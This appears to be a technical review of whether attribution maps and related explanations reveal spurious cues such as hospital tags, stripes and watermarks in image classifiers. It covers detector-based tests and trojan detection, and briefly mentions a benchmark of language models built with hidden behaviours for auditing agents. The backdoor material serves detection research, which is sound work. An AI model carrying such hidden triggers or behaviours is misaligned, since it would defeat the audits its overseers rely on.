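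For tagged test images, contaminated models had more tagged X-rays among their most influential training examples. An investigator could notice this if she started with a tagged image and looked for what the examples had in common. But a standard quality check would have misled her. It measures how many of the most influential examples belong to the test image's class, on the assumption that a good model should learn about pre-puberty hands from other pre-puberty hands. The contaminated models did better on this check because all the tagged training images were in the pre-puberty class, so a model that matched tags would also match classes. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the check can create "illusory confidence" in a contaminated model.

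### Checking a cue that you already suspect

The researchers' practical advice covers only visible cues. If the engineer with the knee model suspects that a tag makes the model predict grade 2, she should compute attribution maps for the grade 2 output on X-rays that contain the tag. With TCAV, she should collect tagged images and test the tag as a concept against grade 2. To use influential training examples, she should start from a tagged test image and check whether the top-ranked examples also have tags.

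This is sensible advice for avoiding a missed cue, but it doesn't prevent false alarms. If the attribution map highlights the tag, she still needs to know whether a clean model's map would highlight it too. For a tag, the spurious score is a better test, and it doesn't require an attribution map or a second model.

The advice is more useful when a cue is hard to add or remove. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip fracture model that relied on scanner type. An investigator can't paste one scanner's characteristics onto an image from another, but she could collect images from each scanner and test scanner type as a concept. However, such a cue may be more like the blur than the tag, and TCAV failed to detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it.

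### How different are two clean models?

Adebayo and colleagues' most important claim is that the attribution methods do not indicate the presence of a tag or stripes when the investigator doesn't know about them. They base this claim on the cause-for-concern scores, which by their own definition must be high to support it. For three of the four methods, the scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42, which the paper's scale treats as weak similarity or just above it, so the maps of clean and contaminated models did differ on cue-free images. Only the scores for Guided Backpropagation, 0.64 to 0.75, fit the claim.

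The cause-for-concern scores for the blur were almost the same as for the tag, at 0.22 to 0.38 for the same three methods and 0.64 to 0.71 for Guided Backpropagation. However, the paper also says that the finding "reverses" for the blur.

A difference between the maps of a clean and a contaminated model does not by itself show that the maps reveal the cue, because two networks trained from different random starting points can produce different maps even if neither has learned a planted cue. To tell how much of the difference comes from the cue, an investigator needs to know how similar the maps of two clean models are. Adebayo and colleagues do not report this comparison, although they trained five models for each condition.

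The closest substitute comes from *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024). Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, without planting a cue. The similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.163 for the input gradient, 0.227 for SmoothGrad and 0.270 for Integrated Gradients. All three scores are lower than the corresponding scores for clean and contaminated models in the tag experiment, so maps can differ as much as they did in that experiment without any planted cue.

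Other studies also found that explanations differ greatly between networks of the same design. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), researchers trained the same type of network twice on medical images and found that the saliency maps differed considerably for every method they tested. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) traces such differences to training. Networks that started from different random seeds had learned different internal features, so even faithful explanations of them would differ.

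None of this gives the right baseline for the hand and knee X-rays, because SSIM depends heavily on the kind of image. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) compared maps of clothing images from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. Although the tasks were unrelated, the networks' input gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70. The correlation between their rankings of pixels by importance was only 0.0013. The maps apparently looked alike because they followed the shape of the same shirt or shoe.

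In another experiment from that study, the researchers trained networks to tell birds from dogs, with some training images mislabeled. They compared these networks' maps of the mislabeled images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods. A score of 0.37 between a clean and a contaminated X-ray model would indicate a large effect of the tag if two clean X-ray models also scored between 0.73 and 0.99, but no measurable effect if they scored 0.37. The published results are compatible with both possibilities.

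The labels "weak" and "moderate" don't resolve this question either. Random noise is a poor reference point because two maps of the same X-ray share outlines and empty areas, unlike two noise images. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) instead counts two maps as similar enough only if their SSIM is at least 0.99, a threshold based on ratings from people who compared images of different quality. Every pair of models in the tag and blur experiments would fail that test, including those explained with Guided Backpropagation.

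The baseline would also differ between methods. Grad-CAM, which Adebayo and colleagues did not include in 2022, seems to vary much less between training runs. Its maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.872 in Ye and Farnia's experiment, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports highly consistent Grad-CAM maps across ten random seeds. This consistency could make the effect of a planted cue easier to detect. But the high SSIM comes partly from Grad-CAM's large, smooth blocks. When Ye and Farnia compared the 500 brightest pixels in each pair of maps, the average overlap was equivalent to only about 100 shared pixels.

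The existing models would be enough to provide the missing baseline. Five clean models form ten different pairs, and five clean and five contaminated models form 25 mixed pairs. On the same cue-free images, one could calculate

$$\Delta = \overline{\mathrm{SSIM}}_{\text{clean, clean}} - \overline{\mathrm{SSIM}}_{\text{clean, contaminated}}$$

where each term is the average over its pairs. A value near zero would mean that the contaminated models' maps differ from clean ones no more than clean ones differ among themselves. A clearly positive value would mean that contamination changes the maps by more than ordinary training noise does. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, give another reason to insist on a baseline: in their test, maps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the cause-for-concern measure.

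Even a large $\Delta$ would not mean that the engineer could discover the tag, because the measure compares two models and she has only one. She would have to look at its maps of untagged X-rays and recognise that something was wrong. We can't tell from a score of 0.37 whether the contaminated model's map looks suspicious or like a different but equally plausible map of a hand. The cause-for-concern measure also covers only one way of not knowing about a cue. It leaves out the case where an engineer who has never thought about hospital tags opens a tagged X-ray.

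## Whether the maps carry information that people cannot see

A similarity score for two maps cannot show whether they differ because of the cue or because the two networks started training from different random weights. Cardozo and colleagues avoid this problem by training many contaminated and uncontaminated models and testing whether anything in the explanations consistently distinguishes the two groups. Their subtitle, "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations", is a direct reply to the title of Adebayo and colleagues' paper.

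### A classifier in place of the investigator

Cardozo and colleagues use a second model, a detector, in place of a user who looks at one explanation and guesses whether the explained model relies on a spurious cue. The detector receives only the explanation and outputs "contaminated" or "clean".

For each planted cue, they trained 100 contaminated and 100 clean networks from different starting weights, using 80% of the images. They then took images from a further 14%, paired each with a network chosen at random from 70 of each kind, computed the explanation, and trained the detector on the results. They tested the detector on the remaining 30 networks of each kind and the last 6% of the images. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would score 0.5.

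The detector is tested on networks it was not trained on, so memorising the quirks of particular networks doesn't help it, and neither does variation among clean networks. It has to find a difference that persists across random starts, so its score has the baseline that the cause-for-concern measure lacked.

Statisticians already used classifiers in this way. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, a 2016 paper by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, proposes testing whether two samples come from the same distribution by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the distributions are the same, the classifier's accuracy on new examples should be close to chance.

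The connection with information theory comes from the detector's training loss. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of maps from clean and contaminated models. If both kinds of model are equally common, the probability that a map $m$ came from a contaminated one is

$$\eta(m) = \frac{P_1(m)}{P_0(m) + P_1(m)}$$

The detector outputs its own estimate $f(m)$. Its average cross-entropy loss, measured in bits, splits into two parts:

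$$\ell(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(\eta(m))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\eta(m)\,\|\,f(m))\big]$$

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew $\eta$ exactly. The second is the penalty for the detector's errors in estimating it. Before anyone sees the map, the uncertainty is one bit, as with a coin toss. The average amount that the map removes is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Therefore

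$$\ell(f) = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_0, P_1) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\eta(m)\,\|\,f(m))\big]$$

With a near-perfect detector, the last term vanishes and $1 - \ell$ equals the divergence. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, because their detectors were rarely that good and a few confident mistakes can make the loss arbitrarily large.

Accuracy still puts a floor under the divergence. By Fano's inequality, a detector with accuracy $A$ implies

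$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} \geq 1 + A\log_2 A + (1-A)\log_2(1-A)$$

An accuracy of 0.8, for instance, means that each map carries at least 0.28 bits about whether its model is contaminated. Accuracy doesn't set an upper limit on this information, because the detector may be too weak to find all of it. A score of 0.5 could therefore reflect a weak detector, though Cardozo and colleagues treat it as a sign that the explanation very probably contains nothing useful. The power of such tests depends heavily on the choice of classifier, according to the review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023).

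### Results on simple shapes

The images came from reduced versions of two artificial datasets. dSprites contains flat shapes such as hearts and ovals, and 3dshapes contains computer-generated scenes with a solid object. The networks had to name the shape. In each experiment one class had a planted cue, which was a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe near the left edge, or random noise over the whole image. Cardozo and colleagues used Integrated Gradients for the attribution maps, with these results:

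| Dataset and cue | All images | Cue's class, no cue | Other classes, no cue | Cue's class, with cue | Other classes, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
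| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

By the inequality above, the overall scores for dSprites correspond to at least 0.14 to 0.34 bits per map.

The most surprising scores are for cue-free images of other classes. If the stripe goes with hearts, these are ovals with no stripe. An accurate map should not show the cue there, and Cardozo and colleagues confirmed this with simulated "ideal" maps that highlight the stripe, or the place where it would be, only when the stripe or a heart is present. On ovals without a stripe, the detector scored 0.49 with these ideal maps, compared with 0.59 to 0.69 on dSprites and at least 0.98 on 3dshapes with real maps. Real maps therefore contain traces of contamination that an accurate map of the cue would not.

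Cardozo and colleagues report seeing nothing in those 3dshapes maps that a person could use. This is their own impression, since they ran no user study. They also don't establish what the detector responds to. A network with an easy cue for one class may learn less about shape, which would change how it processes every image. The detector would then be responding to a side effect of contaminated training rather than the stripe itself.

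Traces on cue-free images are sometimes visible. In Birchfield's experiment with cats and automobiles, 92% of the Grad-CAM maps for images without the white square were brightest in the corner where the square would have been. The figure was 56% for the input gradient, and the clean network rarely showed this pattern with either method. Someone who looked through a few dozen Grad-CAM maps and saw the same empty corner highlighted each time would have good reason to ask why.

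The detector also beat chance with the two other kinds of explanation that Cardozo and colleagues tested. Influential training examples scored 0.80 to 0.89 on dSprites, slightly better than the attribution maps, but only 0.68 to 0.87 on 3dshapes. A method that extracts concepts from the network scored between 0.57 and 0.74. The best kind of explanation differed between the two datasets, so these results don't support a general ranking.

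### Similarity scores for perfect and meaningless maps

Cardozo and colleagues also used simulated maps to check the three measures from the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues. They compared the ideal maps for the stripe with the same maps after adding noise, and with maps of nothing but noise:

| Simulated maps | Detector accuracy | Known-cue detection | Cause-for-concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
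| Ideal | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Ideal with added noise | 0.702 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Pure noise | 0.512 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Detector accuracy falls to chance for pure noise, as it should. The cause-for-concern measure gives a perfect explanation and a worthless one nearly the same score, and Adebayo and colleagues would read either score as a serious warning.

The ideal maps probably score so high because a thin stripe affects few of the windows that SSIM averages. The noise score is harder to explain, since Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between images of random noise. The most likely explanation is that the noise was very faint relative to the range of pixel values the user declared. The constants in the SSIM formula depend on that range, so they would outweigh such faint noise and make any two maps look identical. If so, the figure of 0.996 shows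 that a threshold such as 0.75 has no fixed meaning from one study to the next, though the lower scores for hand and knee X-rays could still be meaningful.

The results for real maps are a stronger criticism. With the square on 3dshapes, the maps of clean and contaminated models had a cause-for-concern score of 0.83, which is high on Adebayo and colleagues' scale, but the detector told them apart every time. Two sets of maps can be similar on average and still differ in a small, consistent way.

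Cardozo and colleagues also object that the older measures can't rank different kinds of explanation, because similarity between heatmaps and similarity between lists of training examples have different units. Detector accuracy has the same meaning for both. Their figures for the older measures may be unreliable, because all nine scores for influential examples are identical on dSprites and 3dshapes to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

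### What the detector has and the investigator lacks

Cardozo and colleagues trained the detector on 140 networks labelled as contaminated or clean, and the contaminated ones all relied on a stripe, the same cue used in the test. The labels didn't include the stripe's location, but the detector could still learn from them what stripe-dependent networks have in common. Training a detector on stripes and testing it on squares would have been closer to looking for an unknown cue, but they did not do this.

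An engineer could build such a detector only for a cue she can plant herself, and the spurious score is a more direct test for such a cue.

Her model would also differ from the training examples in many harmless ways. The clean networks in the experiment all came from one training procedure, so the scores don't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a network that another laboratory trained differently. Even within the experiment, there were only 30 clean networks, and a detector that raises no false alarms on them could still have a true false alarm rate of almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The images in the experiment are also far simpler than X-rays.

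The scores may be too low in one respect, because the detector judges a single map, while an investigator can compute maps for thousands of images. If each verdict were right 72% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 maps would be right about 99% of the time. But the detector is likely to err in the same direction on maps from the same network, so the real gain would be smaller.

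*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) provides a way to describe the gap between the detector and the investigator. Its example is an intercepted message in code. In the standard mathematical sense the message contains a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, but a reader without the key learns nothing. The theory therefore measures information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to use:

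$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

Here $Y$ is the fact of interest, $Z$ is the evidence, and the two $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ terms are the lowest average losses that any predictor in the family can achieve without the evidence and with it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can have high total information and low usable information if it encodes the answer in a complicated way.

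For attribution maps, $Y$ is whether the model is contaminated and $Z$ is the map. Cardozo and colleagues measured what a trained classifier can use. An engineer's family is the set of judgements she can make by eye, which may be much smaller than the classifier's. The definition can overstate what even she can use, because it assumes that she applies the best of these judgements. For example, the maps of contaminated models might be slightly dimmer along the left edge. She could easily see this once somebody pointed it out, but without labelled examples she couldn't know that it indicates contamination.

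### Comparing a suspect model with normal ones

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) evaluate explanations without labelled examples of bad models. They call a model anomalous if it differs from a reference set of normal models, and test whether its explanations also differ. The explanations include attribution maps and visualisations of features inside the network.

The methods detected stark anomalies, such as a strong bias towards recognising objects by shape and the effects of adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to fool it. The methods were worse at detecting subtler anomalies, such as those in networks trained on incomplete data. A hospital tag that appears in a few X-rays seems closer to the subtle kind, since it may barely change how the network treats most images.

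Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether explanations could pick out the inputs on which an anomalous network misbehaves. Some of their networks contained a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears. The explanations generally failed to separate images with the trigger from images without it. This is a serious weakness for discovery, because an engineer who learns that her network is unusual still has to find the X-rays on which it misbehaves.

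A simple calculation helps explain why labelled examples make such a difference. Suppose a map has 10,000 pixels, and that among clean models each pixel's score varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. Contamination raises the score of 100 pixels by $\sigma$. An investigator with only normal models for comparison might measure the suspect map's squared distance from their average. Contamination adds $100\sigma^2$ to this distance, but random variation between clean models has a standard deviation of

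$$\sigma^2\sqrt{2 \times 10{,}000} \approx 141\sigma^2$$

so the change is lost in the noise. A detector that has learned which 100 pixels matter can add up their scores alone. Contamination raises that sum by $100\sigma$, against a standard deviation of only $10\sigma$, and the detector would almost never miss it. An engineer who suspects the tag is in the same position as this detector, because she knows where to look. One who has never thought of tags has to work with the overall distance.

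Even the overall distance requires normal models for comparison. If the engineer trained them on images from the same hospital, they would probably learn to use the tag too, and the contaminated network would look normal beside them. She would also need many of them, because with only nine, a suspect network that was actually normal would have a 1 in 10 chance of being the most unusual of the ten.

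### Detectors trained on many compromised models

Security researchers have taken the idea of a trained detector furthest, because they can produce compromised models in large numbers. A trojan here is a backdoor that an attacker deliberately puts into a model. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) used attribution to diagnose networks in this way two years before Cardozo and colleagues.

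*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Competing teams built trojan detectors and submitted them for testing on models the teams had not seen. One team computed attributions for known clean and trojaned models, trained a binary classifier on them, and applied it to programs that check PDF files for malware. The area under its ROC curve reached 0.99, which means the detector would score a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one 99% of the time.

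Another team worked with software agents that move through a simulated world containing lava. Its detector identified trojaned agents from the gradients of their outputs with respect to what they observed, and it needed only ordinary observations without the trigger. The area under the curve was 0.99, and it was still 0.98 in a later round with new environments and no tuning. This is better evidence than the experiments with simple shapes that a detector can generalise beyond the setting it learned from. In one published example, the difference between the maps is visible, because the trojaned agent's map lacks the negative scores that steer the clean agent away from the lava.

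Such results depend on having suitable training examples. Reese and colleagues report that the teams needed significant work to adapt a technique to a new kind of model or data. They also tested detectors from three rounds of the image competition on models from the other rounds. Many did well in the round they were built for and poorly in the others, although one team's later submissions held up better. The detectors used a variety of techniques, so this did not test attribution specifically. On attribution, they warn that Integrated Gradients results depend heavily on the chosen baseline, and that triggers may leave no clear mark in tasks such as finding objects in a scene.

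A trojan detector also has an advantage over an auditor of accidental cues, because attackers' triggers share some features and researchers can plant thousands of them. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary models develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, for example by associating cows with grass, but nobody has a labelled collection of the accidental cues that future models will learn.

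*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) presents a method for ordinary shortcuts that compares attribution maps from three models: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute from the same images. The method ranks image regions by attribution for each model, tests whether the rankings match as they would if the audited model used a shortcut, and can then show which regions contributed. Because the investigator must choose the attribute and have labels for it, the method is a careful way to confirm a shortcut that is already suspected. A follow-up, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), sorts images into groups with similar patterns and studies whether the groups help an auditor decide which images to inspect, but it builds on the same comparison.

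*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether an investigator benefits from the information a tool provides. The researchers built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and an AI agent that investigates them with a choice of tools. Some tools performed well on their own but did not make the agent more successful, which the researchers call a "tool-to-agent gap". Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that examine only the model's inputs and outputs.

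## Attribution to watermarks the model does not rely on

An engineer who has no trained detector must decide from the attribution map which highlighted structure, if any, is a spurious cue that the model relies on. False alarms are a bigger problem when she has no particular cue in mind. Suppose a method highlights 90% of the structures that a model relies on and 50% of those it ignores. If she thinks there is an even chance that the model uses the hospital tag, seeing the tag highlighted raises her estimate from 50% to 64%. Now suppose she has no specific suspicion, and the X-ray contains 20 structures that should have no bearing on the diagnosis, one of which the model relies on. On average the method highlights about ten of the 20, and each highlighted structure has only about a 9% chance of being the one the model relies on.

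She could test all ten by editing the image, if they are easy to edit, or she could settle on the most conspicuous one and stop looking. Adebayo and colleagues could not determine how common such errors are from their false alarm measure, although Sun and colleagues saw signs of them with Guided Backpropagation. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a highlighted watermark is evidence that the model learned to use it.

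### Cats, dogs and a translucent watermark

Clark and colleagues reduced 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to 128 by 128 pixels and made three versions of the data. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a light, translucent watermark near the top of the picture. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it did not help predict the label. The third had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random starts for each of five data splits.

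The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. The area under their ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.92 on test data with the same 80/20 pattern. It fell to 0.79 when half of each class had the watermark, and to 0.86 when no photograph did. The balanced networks, trained on the second version, scored 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

The researchers then computed maps for every test photograph with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), Gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP scores from gradients, and Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation that blocks only the negative signals in the backward pass. Their measure is the relative importance of the watermarked area:

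$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}$$

Here $W$ is the set of 1,983 watermark pixels, $D$ is the total number of pixels (16,384), and $|a_i|$ is the absolute score of pixel $i$, averaged over the colour channels. A value of 2 means that the watermark covers 12% of the pixels and receives 24% of the attribution.

These are the averages for photographs of cats. Those for dogs were slightly lower.

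| Method | Contaminated networks, watermark present | Balanced networks, watermark present | Networks that never saw a watermark, watermark present | Contaminated networks, no watermark present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.10 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
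| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 1.01 |

Every method highlighted the watermark in every kind of network, most strongly in the networks trained on images without watermarks. A Laplace filter, which marks edges in the photograph without using any network, scored 1.79.

The presence of a watermark in the photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the network was contaminated or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. Including the networks trained without watermarks raises the share explained by training to between 8% and 31%, but much of this comes from those networks' unusually high scores, which would mislead an auditor.

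The 3% figure understates how informative the maps are, because most of the variation comes from adding and removing the watermark. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the published averages and standard errors for LRP-αβ on watermarked cats imply that a score from contaminated networks would exceed one from balanced networks about 75% of the time. (Each score is an average over five networks, so single networks would be harder to tell apart.) This fits Cardozo and colleagues' finding that a trained classifier can extract information from such maps.

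An engineer with only one network learns much less. Suppose she counts the watermark as highlighted when its relative importance is above 1.5. By the same calculation, Integrated Gradients would highlight it in about 95% of the maps from contaminated networks and 82% of those from balanced ones. The first rate is less than 1.2 times the second, so a highlighted watermark should barely change her opinion of whether her network is contaminated.

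### Five explanations for the highlighting

Clark and colleagues set out in advance what they would expect to see under five hypotheses:

| What drives the attribution | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the label | Contaminated networks score well above the others, and similarly with and without the watermark | Slightly above balanced networks, below networks that never saw a watermark, and close to 1 without the watermark |
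| Suppression of noise | Balanced networks score well above those that never saw a watermark | The reverse |
| Novelty | Only networks that never saw a watermark score high | They scored highest, but the others also scored high |
| Visual prominence | All networks score much higher when the watermark is present | As predicted |
| Something else, or a mixture | No single pattern | Some differences remain that prominence does not explain |

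The first prediction includes photographs without the watermark because its absence from a fixed position is also evidence that the photograph shows a cat. This part of the test is demanding, since attribution methods do not easily show that something is absent. Putting the watermark in random positions gave similar results.

They conclude that visual prominence, which they call salience, is the main cause. They write that the results rule out the first three hypotheses, but later concede that information and novelty may both contribute. The later statement fits the results better, because all five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance in contaminated networks than in balanced ones.

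The high scores of the networks that never saw a watermark in training are also hard to interpret. Their AUROC was 0.90 on ordinary photographs but 0.85 on test data with the 80/20 pattern, so the unfamiliar watermark evidently disturbed their predictions. Some of the attribution to it may therefore be accurate, even though the networks had not learned it as a shortcut. The balanced networks are a cleaner comparison because they had seen as many watermarks as the contaminated networks and did equally well with or without them.

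### Brightness as a cue

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and gave the networks hue, lightness and saturation as separate channels. For the contaminated networks, they darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. These networks depended heavily on brightness, with an AUROC of 0.97 on similar data but 0.64 on data where brightness was unrelated to the label.

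Darkness was as useful for recognising animals as brightness was for vehicles, so attribution to the lightness channel should have increased in both cases. Four of the five methods instead attributed more to the channel in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of what the network had learned. Only deconvolution attributed more to it in both kinds of altered picture, and it did so only in contaminated networks, as an auditor would want.

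The researchers also repeated the watermark experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed almost identically. But for contaminated networks, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, while Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it more.

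For Integrated Gradients, much of this comes from the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in its formula, since the default baseline $x'$ is zero everywhere. For a watermark pixel at 90% brightness, this factor is 0.9 on the usual scale and 0.1 on the reversed scale. If the average gradient is the same, the pixel's score on the reversed scale is one ninth as large.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) had already described the method as blind to whatever colour the baseline has. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended black for recognising objects because a black image contains none, and noted that it may also give cleaner pictures of edges. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) proposes averaging over baselines $x'$ drawn from a dataset:

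$$\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a random point on the path from the baseline to the image. With this version, no single colour automatically receives zero importance. Clark and colleagues did not test it, so the reversal is stronger evidence against a common default setting than against every form of the method. However, many users rely on the defaults.

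### When a model should use a feature unrelated to the label

An attribution method can also mark a watermark correctly, in the sense that the model uses it, when the watermark is not a shortcut. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a small linear example. Let $z$ be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let a watermark of varying strength $\eta$ appear on both. One feature measures the animal with the watermark over it, and another measures the watermark on plain background:

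$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The strength of the watermark, $x_2$, is unrelated to the animal, so it cannot predict the label by itself. The first feature is ambiguous by itself, because $x_1 = 4$ could mean a cat under a watermark of strength 5 or a dog under one of strength 3. But the model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$ is always right, and it needs a weight of −1 on $x_2$ even though $x_2$ has no statistical relation to the label.

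Such a feature is a suppressor variable, which improves predictions by cancelling out noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model may use the patient's age to correct for this.

For a dog under a watermark of strength 5, the two features have values 6 and 5, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline scores them 6 and −5. Wilming and colleagues prove that the input gradient, LIME and SHAP also attribute importance to the suppressor in a slightly more general version of the problem, where its weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse, so this attribution would pass tests that evaluate a map by deleting the highlighted features.

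If an engineer mistook $x_2$ for a shortcut and deleted it, the resulting model, $f(x) = z + \eta$, would be worse. She could avoid this mistake with the switching test from the study by Adebayo and colleagues, because adding a watermark to the photograph raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same amount and the output doesn't change.

Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to give a non-zero score only to features that are statistically associated with the label. Some methods meet this condition in the example by using the training data as well as the model. One scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. But spurious cues are also associated with the label, so the method can separate them from suppressors but not from real signs of disease.

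Attribution methods that account for correlations in the data can also raise false alarms by crediting features the model doesn't use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of calculating Shapley values. The first breaks the correlations between features. For a linear model, it gives feature $i$ the score $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average, so a feature the model doesn't use gets zero. The second keeps the correlations, and when it was applied to a linear model trained to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, it also credited body mass index, which was not in the model.

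Chen and colleagues, who include two developers of SHAP, consider the first calculation better for most explanations of a model and the second better for scientific discovery. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs to know whether the model uses the tag, which the second calculation cannot establish, and whether the tag predicts the label in the training data, which the first does not address.

### How far the watermark result generalises

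The linear example also shows a weakness in the cats-and-dogs experiment. Without a watermark, the scores for the dog are 1 and 0. With a watermark of strength 5, they are 6 and −5. The scores add up to 1 in both cases, but the sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to 11. Clark and colleagues took absolute values throughout, so the watermark could appear very important even if the network cancelled it out.

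The signed scores of Integrated Gradients sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, so adding a watermark changes their total by the same amount as it changes the output. Signed maps might have separated the contaminated networks from the balanced ones more clearly, but an engineer who can add the watermark can measure the change in output without a map. Absolute values are also common in practice, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses them in its own maps.

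The developers of these methods do not appear to have answered Clark and colleagues directly, but some answered a similar criticism years earlier. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks. They suspected that simple features detected in the first layers dominated the maps. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the developers of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), Integrated Gradients passes the random-weights test if the maps keep the signs of the attributions.

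Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, add that accurate maps of different networks should share some structure. A network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the early layers and $g$ is the rest. If $\phi$ does not respond to some part of the image, that part cannot affect the output, whatever $g$ does. When the researchers randomised only the later layers of a network, the outline of a fish stayed bright and the surface of a lake stayed dark.

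Sharp edges on a watermark could dominate the maps of differently trained networks for the same reason. This is a fair defence of the methods' accuracy, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. She wants to know what the network does with its response to the watermark, and the watermark's brightness in the maps may mostly reflect how strong that response is.

Another objection is that the contaminated networks relied on the watermark only in part. A network that looked at nothing else would have an AUROC of

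$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80$$

on data with the 80/20 pattern, and 0.5 on balanced data. The actual networks scored 0.92 and 0.79, so they also used the animals, and even perfect maps might have differed only moderately from those of the balanced networks. The lightness experiment partly answers this, because reliance there was much stronger and most of the methods still followed the brightness of the test image.

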